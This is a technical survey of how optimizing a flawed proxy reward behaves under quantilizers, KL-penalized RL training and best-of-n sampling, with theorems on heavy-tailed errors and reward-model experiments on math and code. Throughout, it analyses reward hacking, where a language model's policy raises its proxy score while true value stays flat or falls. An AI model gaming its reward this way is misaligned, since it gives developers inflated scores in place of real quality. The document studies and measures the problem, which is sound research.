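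In the example where 1% of options are good, keeping the top 10% by score gives a selection that is 10% good, and keeping the top 1.8% gives one that is 55% good. These figures are the same for power-law and exponential errors because every good option still passes in both cases. The figures differ under stricter selection. The top 1% is 29% good with the power-law error and 99.6% good with the exponential error, while the top 0.1% is 2.1% and 99.6% good, respectively. Trying mild selection first would therefore not reveal the difference.

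Taylor's own guarantee doesn't require independence or any assumption about tails. Selection makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost function can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. That limit is 10 when picking from the top 10% and 100 when picking from the top 1%.

Carey turns this into a bound on true value. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action and overrates actions by at most k on average under the base distribution. Then the average true value of a quantilizer's choices is at least their average score minus k/q. Under these assumptions alone, no other strategy can guarantee more than the best quantilizer. But the bound can be very loose. In the example, the average error is 2 and a threshold of 11 keeps one option in 55 (q = 1/55), so the bound is 16.5 − 110 = −93.5, while the actual average is 5.5. The bound is so much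 lower because it has to hold even if all of the error falls on the actions the quantilizer picks.

Carey shows that if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, only copying the base distribution keeps any guarantee. According to MIRI, Taylor herself noted that quantilizers also depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q compounds over successive choices, so ten choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer built on a generative model is more dangerous than the model to the same extent that it is more powerful. The quantilizer also needs more computation, since finding one output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples.

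Carey tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per task as the base distribution. Systems trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers achieved better true scores. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the recorded attempts only on Hopper, where the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and only with q at 1%. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, which was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but Carey tested neural networks trained to approximate one from a limited set of recordings.

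## Training a policy with a KL penalty

A threshold discards every option below it. Training with a KL penalty reweights the whole distribution of answers instead. Developers look for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is an average over answers drawn from π. Each nat of movement away from the reference policy π₀ costs β units of score. The penalty limits how far a flawed proxy can move the policy, but it corrects none of the proxy's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) regards it as a last resort for this reason, and points out that some recent large-scale training does without it. Kwa and colleagues asked how much protection the penalty gives when errors are occasionally enormous, and answered in their Theorems 1 to 4.

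### The optimal policy

Let E₀ be an average under the reference policy, and suppose that Z = E₀[exp(U/β)] is finite. The exponentially tilted policy is then

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β · ln(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for U in the objective turns it into

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The highest possible value of J is therefore β · ln Z, and only π_β reaches it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) takes its title from this identity. The reference policy acts as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence, and training approximates the posterior.

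A developer can also cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the solution to this version, which is again a tilted policy, with β chosen so that the policy uses up the whole allowance. (Mroueh and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) both use β for the inverse quantity, so a large β in those papers means strong optimization.)

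If scores under the reference policy are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, tilting moves their mean to σ²/β and leaves their spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then σ²/(2β²) nats. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the mean is 2 and the divergence is 2 nats. Halving β to 0.25 doubles the mean to 4 and quadruples the divergence to 8 nats.

What happens to the true value is a matter of covariance. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy changes it by

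E_πβ[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, exp(U/β)/Z),

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the reference policy. V has to go together with the exponential of the score, and an ordinary correlation with the score itself is not enough. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more and more weight to the few answers with the highest scores, so the relation between U and V among those answers decides the result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe their results as free of restrictions on how scores are distributed. But the formula requires a finite Z, which a heavy-tailed score does not have.

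The tilted policy is an ideal that real training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with policies trained with PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms, on summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Both algorithms produced policies that scored well below the tilted policy at every KL divergence tested.

### When no optimum exists

Suppose the score has an exponential tail of scale b, so that P(U > u) = exp(−u/b) for positive u. Its density is exp(−u/b)/b, and multiplying this by exp(u/β) gives

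exp(−u · (1/b − 1/β)) / b.

The total is finite only if β is larger than b. The tilted scores are then exponential again, with mean bβ/(β − b). With b = 1, the mean is 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01. At β = 1 the total is infinite, so the tilted policy does not exist.

The objective then has no upper limit. For b = 1, a policy whose scores are exponential with mean s has a KL divergence of s − 1 − ln s. At β = 1 its objective is s − (s − 1 − ln s) = 1 + ln s, which grows without bound as s increases.

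For scores with tails lighter than every exponential, such as normal scores, Z is finite and an optimum exists at every β. For heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty. Tilting by min(U, m), the score capped at m, shows why. It gives a well-defined policy whose objective is at least β · ln E₀[exp(min(U, m)/β)], and this bound grows without limit as m rises.

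A finite Z alone does not guarantee an optimum. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds the condition that the tilted distribution must also have a finite average score. Scores with a density proportional to exp(−u)/u² for u above 1 violate this condition at β = 1, because tilting leaves a density proportional to 1/u², whose mean is infinite. In this case, no policy attains the supremum of J.

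A real language model's scores are bounded, so the optimal policy exists for every β, but it can still change abruptly as β varies. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow P(U > u) = 1/u³ from 1 upwards, cut off at 10,000. At β = 400, the optimal policy produces scores in the thousands about 1% of the time, and at β = 300 it does so about 97% of the time. The standard deviation of the reference policy's scores is only 0.87, so a developer who looked at ordinary answers would expect either penalty to keep the policy close to the reference.

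### A large gain in score for almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q over the real numbers with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

To build P, choose a constant c and a level t above it. Raise the probability of exceeding t from its original value F̄(t) to c/t, and keep the relative probabilities of the values above t as they were. Scale down everything below t to make room. Values above t average more than t, so the extra probability raises the mean by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is

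(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F̄(t) ) + (1 − c/t) · ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t)) ).

The second term vanishes as t grows, and the first is at most (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)). If the tail is heavy, F̄(t) falls more slowly than exp(−a·t) for any positive a, so ln(1/F̄(t)) eventually stays below a·t. The first term is then below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the first term also goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence.

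For a numerical example, take P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, with c = 10 and t = 10,000. The original mean is 1.5, and a value above 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹². The construction raises that probability to one in a thousand. Values above 10,000 average 15,000, so they add 15 to the mean, which rises to about 16.5. The cost is

0.001 · ln(10⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

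A KL divergence of about 0.02 nats has moved the mean by 17 of the original standard deviations. If the score were normally distributed, the same divergence could have moved its mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations, according to a bound derived below.

The table lists the KL divergence, in nats, of the same construction for four tails with c = 10. The mean rises by 10 to 15 units in every case.

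| Tail of the score | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x⁻³ | 1.06 | 0.020 | 0.00029 |
| exp(−√x) | 0.67 | 0.092 | 0.0099 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

Under the exponential, raising the mean by one unit takes about one nat of KL divergence wherever the extra probability goes, because doubling a value t doubles both its contribution to the mean and ln(1/F̄(t)). Larger values raise the mean more per nat under a heavy tail and less under the normal, so under the normal an optimizer does best with many small improvements. The exponential is the border here for the same reason that it was the border for the existence of an optimum.

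With c fixed at 10, the mean stops rising as t grows, while the KL divergence keeps falling. Kwa and colleagues illustrate how the mean can keep rising as the divergence falls, by raising the probability above t to 1/t^0.8 instead. For the x⁻³ tail, the mean then rises by 9.5 at t = 10,000 and by 150 at t = 10¹⁰, while the divergence drops from 0.012 nats to less than a millionth of a nat.

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) had already found the same effect in finance. Their paper *What's in a ball?* studied risk managers who distrust their model of losses and therefore calculate the worst expected loss among all models within a given KL divergence of it. If the original model has a heavier tail than an exponential, even the smallest KL limit allows models with an infinite expected loss. In the x⁻³ example, replacing 1% of the draws with draws from the tail x⁻¹ makes the mean infinite,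 while the KL divergence is at most 0.009 nats. These worst-case models correspond to the policies with the highest scores when someone maximizes a proxy. Kruse and colleagues considered such worst cases too pessimistic to be useful and designed other divergences to exclude them.

Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which choose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It relies on two features of RLHF: choosing a token fully determines the resulting text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. In the numerical example, one would multiply the probability of each text by 10⁹ if it scores above 10,000 and by 0.999 otherwise. Because this factor depends only on the score, the KL divergence between the new and original distributions is the same for texts as for scores.

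A model generates exactly the reweighted distribution if, after any given beginning, the probability of each next token is its share among the reweighted texts that start that way. The model's KL divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so penalizing individual tokens doesn't make the change easier to detect either. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions have random consequences.

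### Why true value stays at its baseline

The proxy score has risen enormously, and the remaining question is what happened to V. The identity for J also answers this. It holds for any quantity in place of U, and J never exceeds β · ln Z. Putting V − E₀[V] in place of U and 1/λ in place of β gives, for every policy π and every λ > 0,

E_π[V] − E₀[V] ≤ ( KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[exp(λ · (V − E₀[V]))] ) / λ.

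If V is normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm on the right equals λ²σ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it becomes

σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π₀)).

No policy can raise the average of V by more than this, whatever algorithm produced it. Mroueh states the bound for all sub-Gaussian quantities, for which the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2. For tails between those of the normal and exponential distributions, the bound has a second term proportional to the KL divergence.

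Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues states that for any light-tailed V, a bounded KL divergence keeps the average of V bounded, and the average returns to its value under the reference policy as the divergence goes to zero. Their proof finds the tilted distribution and then appeals briefly to continuity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Markov Processes via Variational Principles and Functional Inequalities* (Birrell and Rey-Bellet, 2018) gives a more careful argument. It shows that if E₀[exp(sV)] is finite for s slightly above and slightly below zero, and the KL divergence is small, the average shifts by at most √(2 · Var(V) · KL) plus a term of the order of the KL divergence.

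If V is normally distributed, a policy with the example's KL divergence of 0.0197 nats can raise the average V by at most 0.2 standard deviations, even if the policy is optimized for V directly. The limit is far lower for the policy in the example, which raises the frequency of one group of answers from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. If those were the best trillionth of all answers, they would average about 7 standard deviations above the mean, and their new frequency would raise the average V by about 0.007 standard deviations.

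Unlike the threshold results, this argument does not require V and X to be independent. Whatever their relationship, 999 answers in 1,000 come from the reference policy almost unchanged, and a light-tailed V is never large enough for the remaining one to matter much. Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3 into the result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence goes to zero and whose average score goes to infinity, while their average true value approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's.

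The phrase "no higher than" is needed because the definition of a light tail covers only high values. If V also has a light lower tail, its average returns to the baseline. But if V has a heavy lower tail, because a few answers are disastrously bad, a policy can produce such answers slightly more often and greatly lower the average of V with almost no increase in KL.

The conclusion does not follow if V has a heavy upper tail. A commenter asked about this case under *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, an earlier online version of the argument, and was told that a KL penalty hardly restricts the average of anything heavy-tailed. Policies with tiny KL divergences could then have a huge true value, a huge error, both, or even a huge true value with a hugely negative error. The theorems do not determine which of these to expect.

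The √KL ceiling on the score comes from the score's light tail, so Mroueh suggests raising the ceiling by starting from a reference model whose scores have a somewhat heavier tail. This is sound advice if the heavier tail belongs to V, but if it belongs to the error, the higher ceiling only allows more error.

### Light-tailed and independent errors

In the favourable case, V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no maximum. The average true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β goes to zero (Theorem 4).

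The quickest proof uses the fact that exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). With independence, the average of a product like this is the product of the averages, so the average true value under the optimal policy is

E₀[V · exp(V/β)] · E₀[exp(X/β)] / ( E₀[exp(V/β)] · E₀[exp(X/β)] ).

The factors involving X cancel, leaving m(1/β), where m, the average of V after tilting, is the same function that gave the estimates for single extreme readings. The true value is therefore the same as it would be if the developer could optimize V itself with the same β.

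As β goes to zero, m(1/β) grows without limit, by the same argument that proved Theorem 6 for thresholds. In this case, tilting multiplies the odds of a value below any level c, against a value above c + 1, by at most exp(−1/β), which goes to zero with β.

The error still reduces the gain in V for a given KL divergence, because the optimal policy tilts the distributions of V and the error X separately, and their two divergences add up. If both are normal and V has a standard deviation of 1, a total divergence of 10 nats gives a gain in V of 4.5 when there is no error, 3.2 when the error has the same standard deviation as V, and 0.45 when the error's standard deviation is ten times as large.

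The paper's proof has gaps. It divides the answers at the median score and then assumes that the average true value goes to infinity, which is what it has to show. The formal statement also omits the independence assumption, although the surrounding text makes clear that it applies.

"Light-tailed" is too weak a condition for this theorem as well, because it includes exponential tails. If the error is exponential with scale b, no optimal policy exists when β ≤ b, so the limit as β goes to zero is undefined. For that limit to make sense, both V and X must have tails lighter than every exponential, as normal distributions do. If the error is exponential and V has a maximum, β can only approach b from above. As it does, the average score goes to infinity and the average true value levels off at m(1/b), the same value as under threshold selection.

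### Penalties, caps and bounded rewards

Theorems 1 and 3 and Corollary 1 prove that there are policies with a very high score, a tiny KL divergence and no gain in true value. They do not prove that training finds these policies, and in the example the reference policy produces the required kind of answer only once in a trillion attempts.

The penalized objective doesn't favor these policies over all others either. With β = 1, the policy in the example has an objective of about 16.5. A policy that always produced scores above 10,000 would have a KL divergence of ln(10¹²), or 27.6 nats, and an average score of 15,000, so its objective would be about 900 times as high. Kwa and colleagues therefore think it more likely that score and KL divergence both go to infinity during optimization, which could allow true value to rise too. But a policy that produces only scores above t, in their original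 proportions, is equivalent to threshold selection. By Theorem 5, if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the policy's gain in true value also approaches zero as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues name two common-sense modifications that they expect to make matters worse. One is to pass the average score through a bounded function σ, such as an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, and to maximize

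σ(E_π[U]) − KL(π‖π₀).

The paper prints a plus sign before the divergence, but its reasoning requires a minus. With a heavy-tailed U, some policies bring the first term arbitrarily close to 1 with almost no KL divergence, so the objective can also come arbitrarily close to 1. Any policy whose objective is within 0.01 of 1 must have a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats. If V is normal, its average under such a policy can be at most 0.14 standard deviations above the baseline. So here every near-optimal policy has almost no gain in true value, a stronger result than Corollary 1, which proves only that some policies like this exist. The bounded function applies to the average over all answers. Limiting the score of each answer instead would remove the heavy tail.

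The other modification is to cap the KL divergence, or to keep adjusting β during training so that the divergence stays near a target, as some developers do. Theorem 2 then puts a finite limit on the true value of any policy if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think V will probably end up near its baseline. They support this with an informal model in which a policy has three adjustable features: the quality of its normal answers, how often it produces answers with extreme errors, and how extreme those errors are. More extreme errors raise the score but use up KL divergence, leaving less for the other two features. Once the average score is very high, the optimizer lowers the quality of normal answers because this reduces the score much less than producing extreme errors less often would.

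When the error is independent of V, the tilted policy's gain can be calculated exactly. Let V be normal with standard deviation 1, let the error have the tail x⁻³ cut off at 10,000, and cap the KL divergence at 10 nats. The best policy under this cap is the tilt with β ≈ 342. Its average score is about 3,600, but its average true value is only 1/342, or 0.003 standard deviations, above the baseline. Without error, the same 10 nats would have raised the average V by 4.5 standard deviations. At the optimum, a small increase in KL divergence raises the score by 342 units per nat, whether it is used to shift the error or V. Shifting V gives at least that rate only for the first 0.003 units, so the optimal policy raises V no further.

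In the same example, the result is very different with a fixed penalty of β = 1 and no cap. The optimal policy raises V by a full standard deviation, as the factorization implies, and its average score is close to 10,000. Its KL divergence is about 35 nats, of which V accounts for half a nat and the error for the rest. The gain in V depends entirely on the error being independent of V. The optimal policy almost always produces answers whose errors are close to the maximum, and if those answers tend to be bad, V falls.

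## Picking the best of n sampled answers

Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score U. Its only setting is n. It uses only the order of the scores, whereas a KL penalty also takes their size into account by weighting each answer by exp(U/β).

### From scores to ranks

Replacing every score with its exponential doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, even though it turns a normal score, which has a light tail, into a lognormal one, which has a heavy tail. Under a KL penalty, the same replacement would turn a problem with an optimum at every β into one with no optimum at any β. The tail of the score alone is therefore not enough to predict how well best-of-n will do. The tail of the error still matters because it affects which answers rank highest.

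Let u be the quantile of an answer's score, meaning the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, and let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at quantile u. If no two answers tie, an answer at quantile u wins when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). The average true value of the selected answer is then

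V_n = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this density, and Gui and colleagues base their analysis of best-of-n on it. At n = 1, the weight is the same everywhere, so V₁ is the starting average. At n = 64, the selected answer has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of coming from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to that top 1% would barely change the average over all answers, but it would affect nearly half of the selected ones.

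Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample:

V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ uⁿ · (1 − u) dQ(u).

The new answer changes the selection only if it beats the best one so far, in which case the selection moves from the old winner's quantile to a higher one. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that this move crosses the quantile u. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the step from 64 to 65 samples depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the top 1.5% of scores. As n grows, the peak moves closer to u = 1, and the effect of another sample depends mainly on Q near the very top. Extra samples can lower the average true value V_n only if Q falls somewhere.

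### How far n samples can reach

The density also gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy. Under the reference policy u is uniform, so the divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the winner's quantile. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had quoted as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound when a model can produce the same answer more than once. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward model prefers yes. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always answering yes, so the KL divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most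 likely answer is well below 1, because repeats are then rare.

The highest score among n sampled answers is usually near the score that one answer in n exceeds. The table gives this score for four types of tail.

| Tail of the score | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁹ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | √(2 ln n) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | ln n |
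| exp(−√x) | 5.3 | 47.7 | 191 | 429 | (ln n)² |
| Power law, x⁻³ | 2.2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | n^(1/3) |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the classical result for the first row, that the average maximum of n standard normal scores never exceeds √(2 ln n) and approaches it as n grows. The third row has a Weibull-type tail, exp(−x^θ), so its top score grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). Under a power-law tail, x^(−ν), the top score grows like n^(1/ν), which eventually overtakes any power of ln n.

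With normal scores, best-of-n raises the average score almost as much as any policy with the same KL divergence could. At n = 1,000, its divergence is 5.9 nats and it raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations, while the maximum for that divergence is 3.44. With a heavy tail, it is far less efficient. The x⁻³ example in the previous section reached an average score of 16.5 with a divergence of only 0.02 nats by making some answers a billion times as likely. Best-of-1,000 reaches only 13.5 with 5.9 nats, because it can't make any answer more than 1,000 times as likely. This n-fold limit also gives best-of-n the same upper bound on expected harm as a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/n.

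### Limited scores and vanishing gains

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses such limits to defend best-of-n. It proves that when scores have Weibull-type tails with parameter θ, the average score rises by at most order (ln n)^(1/θ), and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart possible under a KL penalty. However, Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of a bounded V, the average true value returns to its starting level as n grows.

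The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The first limits the proxy score at a fixed n. Under a KL penalty, some policies have an enormous proxy score and almost no divergence, but best-of-n doesn't produce such policies. The second result concerns true value as n increases. Slow growth in the proxy score doesn't guarantee a gain in true value, which depends on whether V or the error accounts for the growth. The first result also doesn't cover power-law tails, although the average score is still finite at any fixed n if it was finite before selection.

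The return to the starting average also follows from the threshold theorems. Given the second-highest of the n scores, the winner is a random draw from all answers that score above it. Best-of-n is therefore threshold selection with a random threshold, which a fraction 2/(n + 1) of all answers exceed on average. As n grows, this threshold rises without limit if the scores have no maximum. The two limits that Kwa and colleagues proved for thresholds then also hold for best-of-n, including the cases where V has no maximum. The guarantee that selection with an independent error is never worse than a random draw also holds.

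In the earlier example, 1% of options have a true value of 10, the rest are worthless, and the error has the tail 1/x². Best-of-n picks a good option 9% of the time at n = 10, 28% at n = 50 and 32% at n = 100, but only 3.6% at n = 1,000 and 1.3% at n = 10,000. The best fixed threshold yields a good option 55% of the time. Best-of-n does worse because the runner-up's score, which acts as its threshold, often lands well above or below the ideal level.

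When each answer is either right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is right, without any assumption about independence. These are the overall odds multiplied by p₁(s)/p₀(s), where p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of right and wrong answers. If this ratio grows without limit at high scores, nearly all top-scoring answers are right. If it approaches 1, they are no better than average, and if it approaches 0, nearly all of them are wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that best-of-n can keep improving as n grows even when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed, provided that the right answers have the dominant tail.

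### Curves with a single peak

If the average true value has only one peak as n grows, someone choosing n can safely stop once it starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem to this effect, that for any bounded true reward, the average true value under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The four possible shapes are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), a fall followed by a rise (which they call "reward grokking"), and steady decline.

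The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose answers have a true value of 1 if their score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The identity gives

V_n = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which climbs to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 around n = 45 and then climbs towards 1. The proof relies on a result about functions that stay fixed as n varies, but applies it to one that changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove the version that holds, which is that V_n has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V_n also has at most one peak, and the first extra sample that fails to help marks the best n. Averaging over easy and hard prompts whose curves peak at different quantiles can produce a Q with several turns.

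For the single-peaked case, Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune. It finds the n at which the derivative of V_n is zero, by solving

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Estimating Q requires true scores for a sample of answers, which might come from a stronger and more expensive judge. In a first test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relation. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a soft version that picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a multiple of their scores. With only the top 5% reversed, a tuned soft version beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50 onwards. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that such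 smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

A second test used less artificial errors. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences generated by a larger reward model, which served as the gold reward. Some runs had 25% label noise. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, a well-chosen n reached the peak. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was to make no selection.

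Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of samples at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. They show that this "Best-of-Poisson" method comes within 0.007 nats of the exponentially tilted policy with the same average score, provided that scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They consider this assumption to lose little generality, because any scores can be converted to quantiles. This is true for best-of-n but not for tilting, which depends on the size of the scores. If the original scores are heavy-tailed, there is no tilted policy to approximate.

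### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with up to 512 samples. They drew the true value V from a uniform distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then added independent errors that were normal, Laplace or Student t. The tail of a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom falls like x^(−ν). They scaled the errors so that the correlation between the proxy and V was 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, and simulated 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination. They counted a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 lay entirely above zero.

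With ν at 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, true value peaked and then declined at all six correlations. With normal errors it never declined, and with Laplace errors it levelled off without a supported decline. A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. At ν = 2.5 and a correlation of 0.5, true value peaked at n = 12 and fell by 0.50 standard deviations by n = 512. At the same ν and a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and fell by 0.30. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 128 and fell by 0.02.

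Student t errors with ν = 10 gave mixed results, and with ν = 30 true value was still rising at n = 512. This is consistent with the theory. A Student t error is heavy-tailed at every ν, so the gain in true value eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), because the top score grows like n^(1/ν). At n = 512 that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, and with ν = 30 it would take about 10³² samples to reach 0.08. With a few hundred samples, an error with ν = 30 therefore behaves much like a normal error.

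For a true value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, Gui and colleagues calculated the best n directly from the identity. It was 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best n, which depends mainly on the weight of the tail. The size of the errors mainly affects the height of the peak.

Even with normal errors, progress becomes very slow. If V is spread continuously up to its maximum, the remaining distance to that maximum shrinks roughly like 1/√(ln n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power.

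When Gui and colleagues repeated the simulations with a normally distributed V, which has no maximum, fewer combinations showed a decline by n = 512, because high proxy scores could come from the tail of V as well as from the tail of the error. Errors with ν = 2.5 still produced the most consistent declines.

### Reward models on mathematics problems

The errors of real reward models may depend on true value. To see how such models behave, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). True value was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four open reward models then scored the answers, with or without the question.

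None of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline up to n = 256 when the reward models were given the question, but one did when they were not. On MATH-500, correctness with the Tulu 3 reward model peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The 1% of answers that this model scored highest were correct less often than the average answer.

Removing the question also changed the format. Reward models normally read a user's question followed by an assistant's answer, but here the answer stood alone as the user's message. Gui and colleagues therefore added two controls that kept the usual format. One replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem. The table shows results for the Tulu model. Rank accuracy is how often the model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one,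 and the top-1% excess is the share of correct answers among the top 1% minus the share among all answers.

| Input | Rank accuracy | Top-1% excess | Best n | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Question omitted, usual format | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Question from another problem | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

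Only the loss in the second row is statistically supported. With the usual format restored, the model performed almost as well without the question as with it, so the missing question cannot by itself explain the failure. The unfamiliar format is the more likely cause. A bias toward long answers doesn't explain the failure either, because the high-scoring answers in the failing condition were shorter than the others, had fewer equations, and less often had a clearly marked final answer. With a reward model from the Skywork series, results kept improving up to n = 256 in every condition except the one with mismatched questions, where the peak at n = 8 was not statistically supported.

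*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports worse results on similar problems, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four other reward models and up to 1,024 samples. On GSM8K, MATH and a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell as the proxy score continued to climb. The larger n and different reward models may each explain part of the difference. Hsu and colleagues attribute the danger to heavy tails, but they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1, which is unrelated to how often very large errors occur.

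### Reward models on code

Gui and colleagues ran a wider test on PPE, a public dataset of answers from four 2024 language models to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Each prompt has 32 answers of known correctness. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of the five tasks, and for each of the 65 pairings they compared the four highest-scoring answers per prompt with the average answer.

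In 59 pairings the top four were correct at least as often as the average. The six exceptions all came from the programming task, MBPP+, which asks for short Python functions.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 0.045 |
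| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | 1 | 0.076 |

Only Eurus-7B's rise and later fall met the statistical standard used in the simulations. Skywork-Llama-8B also did best at n = 2, but its decline may be due to chance. For the other four models, taking a single random answer worked better than selecting from any number of samples. With Starling-7B, picking the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points.

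These failures don't seem to come from rare, enormous errors. The four models that did best at n = 1 all have a rank accuracy below 0.5, so the wrong program gets the higher score more often than not, even among ordinary scores. Since an independent error can't make selection worse than a random draw, the error in these pairings must depend on whether the program is correct.

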